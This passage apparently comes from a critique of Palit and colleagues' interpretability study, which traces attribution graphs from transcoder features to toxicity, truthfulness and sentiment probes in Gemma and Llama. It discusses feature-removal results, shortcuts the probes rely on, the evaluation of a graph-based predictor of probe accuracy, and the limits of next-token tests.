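| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

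Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing the output depend on separable circuits. For toxicity in Gemma, the first two removals fit this conclusion well. But the probe-only features are defined as those that the tracing did not connect to the next token, so removing them should leave the token unchanged if the tracing works. The result therefore supports the accuracy of the graphs more than it shows how the model is organised.

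The results for the shared features are evidence against a clean separation. Removing these features lowered Gemma's toxicity score more than removing the probe-only features did, and it changed the next token in 38% of the texts. The shared features also accounted for most of the truthfulness score. In Llama, removing the probe-only features barely changed the truthfulness score, so the separation did not appear there.

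The tracing is more useful for finding out what a probe detects. Much of the toxicity score came from two features in the first layer, one for insults about a person's intelligence and one for strong expletives and slurs, so this probe seems to react largely to particular words. An important feature for truthfulness responds to names of cities and countries. This makes sense because the training statements were about which city is in which country, but it would hardly help detect a false claim about medicine. The most informative feature for sentiment was equally active in positive and negative texts, and apparently marked the kind of text rather than the opinion in it. Measuring accuracy on test texts similar to the training texts would not reveal these shortcuts.

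Palit and colleagues also used 35 properties of each graph, such as how far a few features dominate it, to predict the probe's accuracy at each layer. The predicted and actual accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer's depth. But the test held out individual combinations of concept and layer, so the predictor could train on neighbouring layers for the same concept, where the graphs and the accuracy are probably similar. Testing whether a graph's shape could replace labelled test data for a new concept would require holding out all the layers of one concept.

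Errors in the transcoder or the probe carry over into the graph. A transcoder only approximates the block it replaces, so it may merge two features or miss one, and the graph will then describe the approximation rather than the original block. The probe may have learned the style of the training texts instead of the intended concept, in which case even an accurate graph will show how the model represents that style.

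A graph that ends at the probe also can't show that the main network uses the concept. The removal test examined only the next token, but a concept may affect what a model writes several sentences later. Palit and colleagues give the example of a report that quotes an abusive message and continues "The platform…". The model may predict "removed", and recognising the abuse could well have contributed to that prediction even though the word isn't abusive. To test this, one could remove the toxicity features and let the model finish the report, then repeat this with a harmless message in place of the abusive one. If the model uses the concept, the removal should make the two reports more alike than they would be without it.
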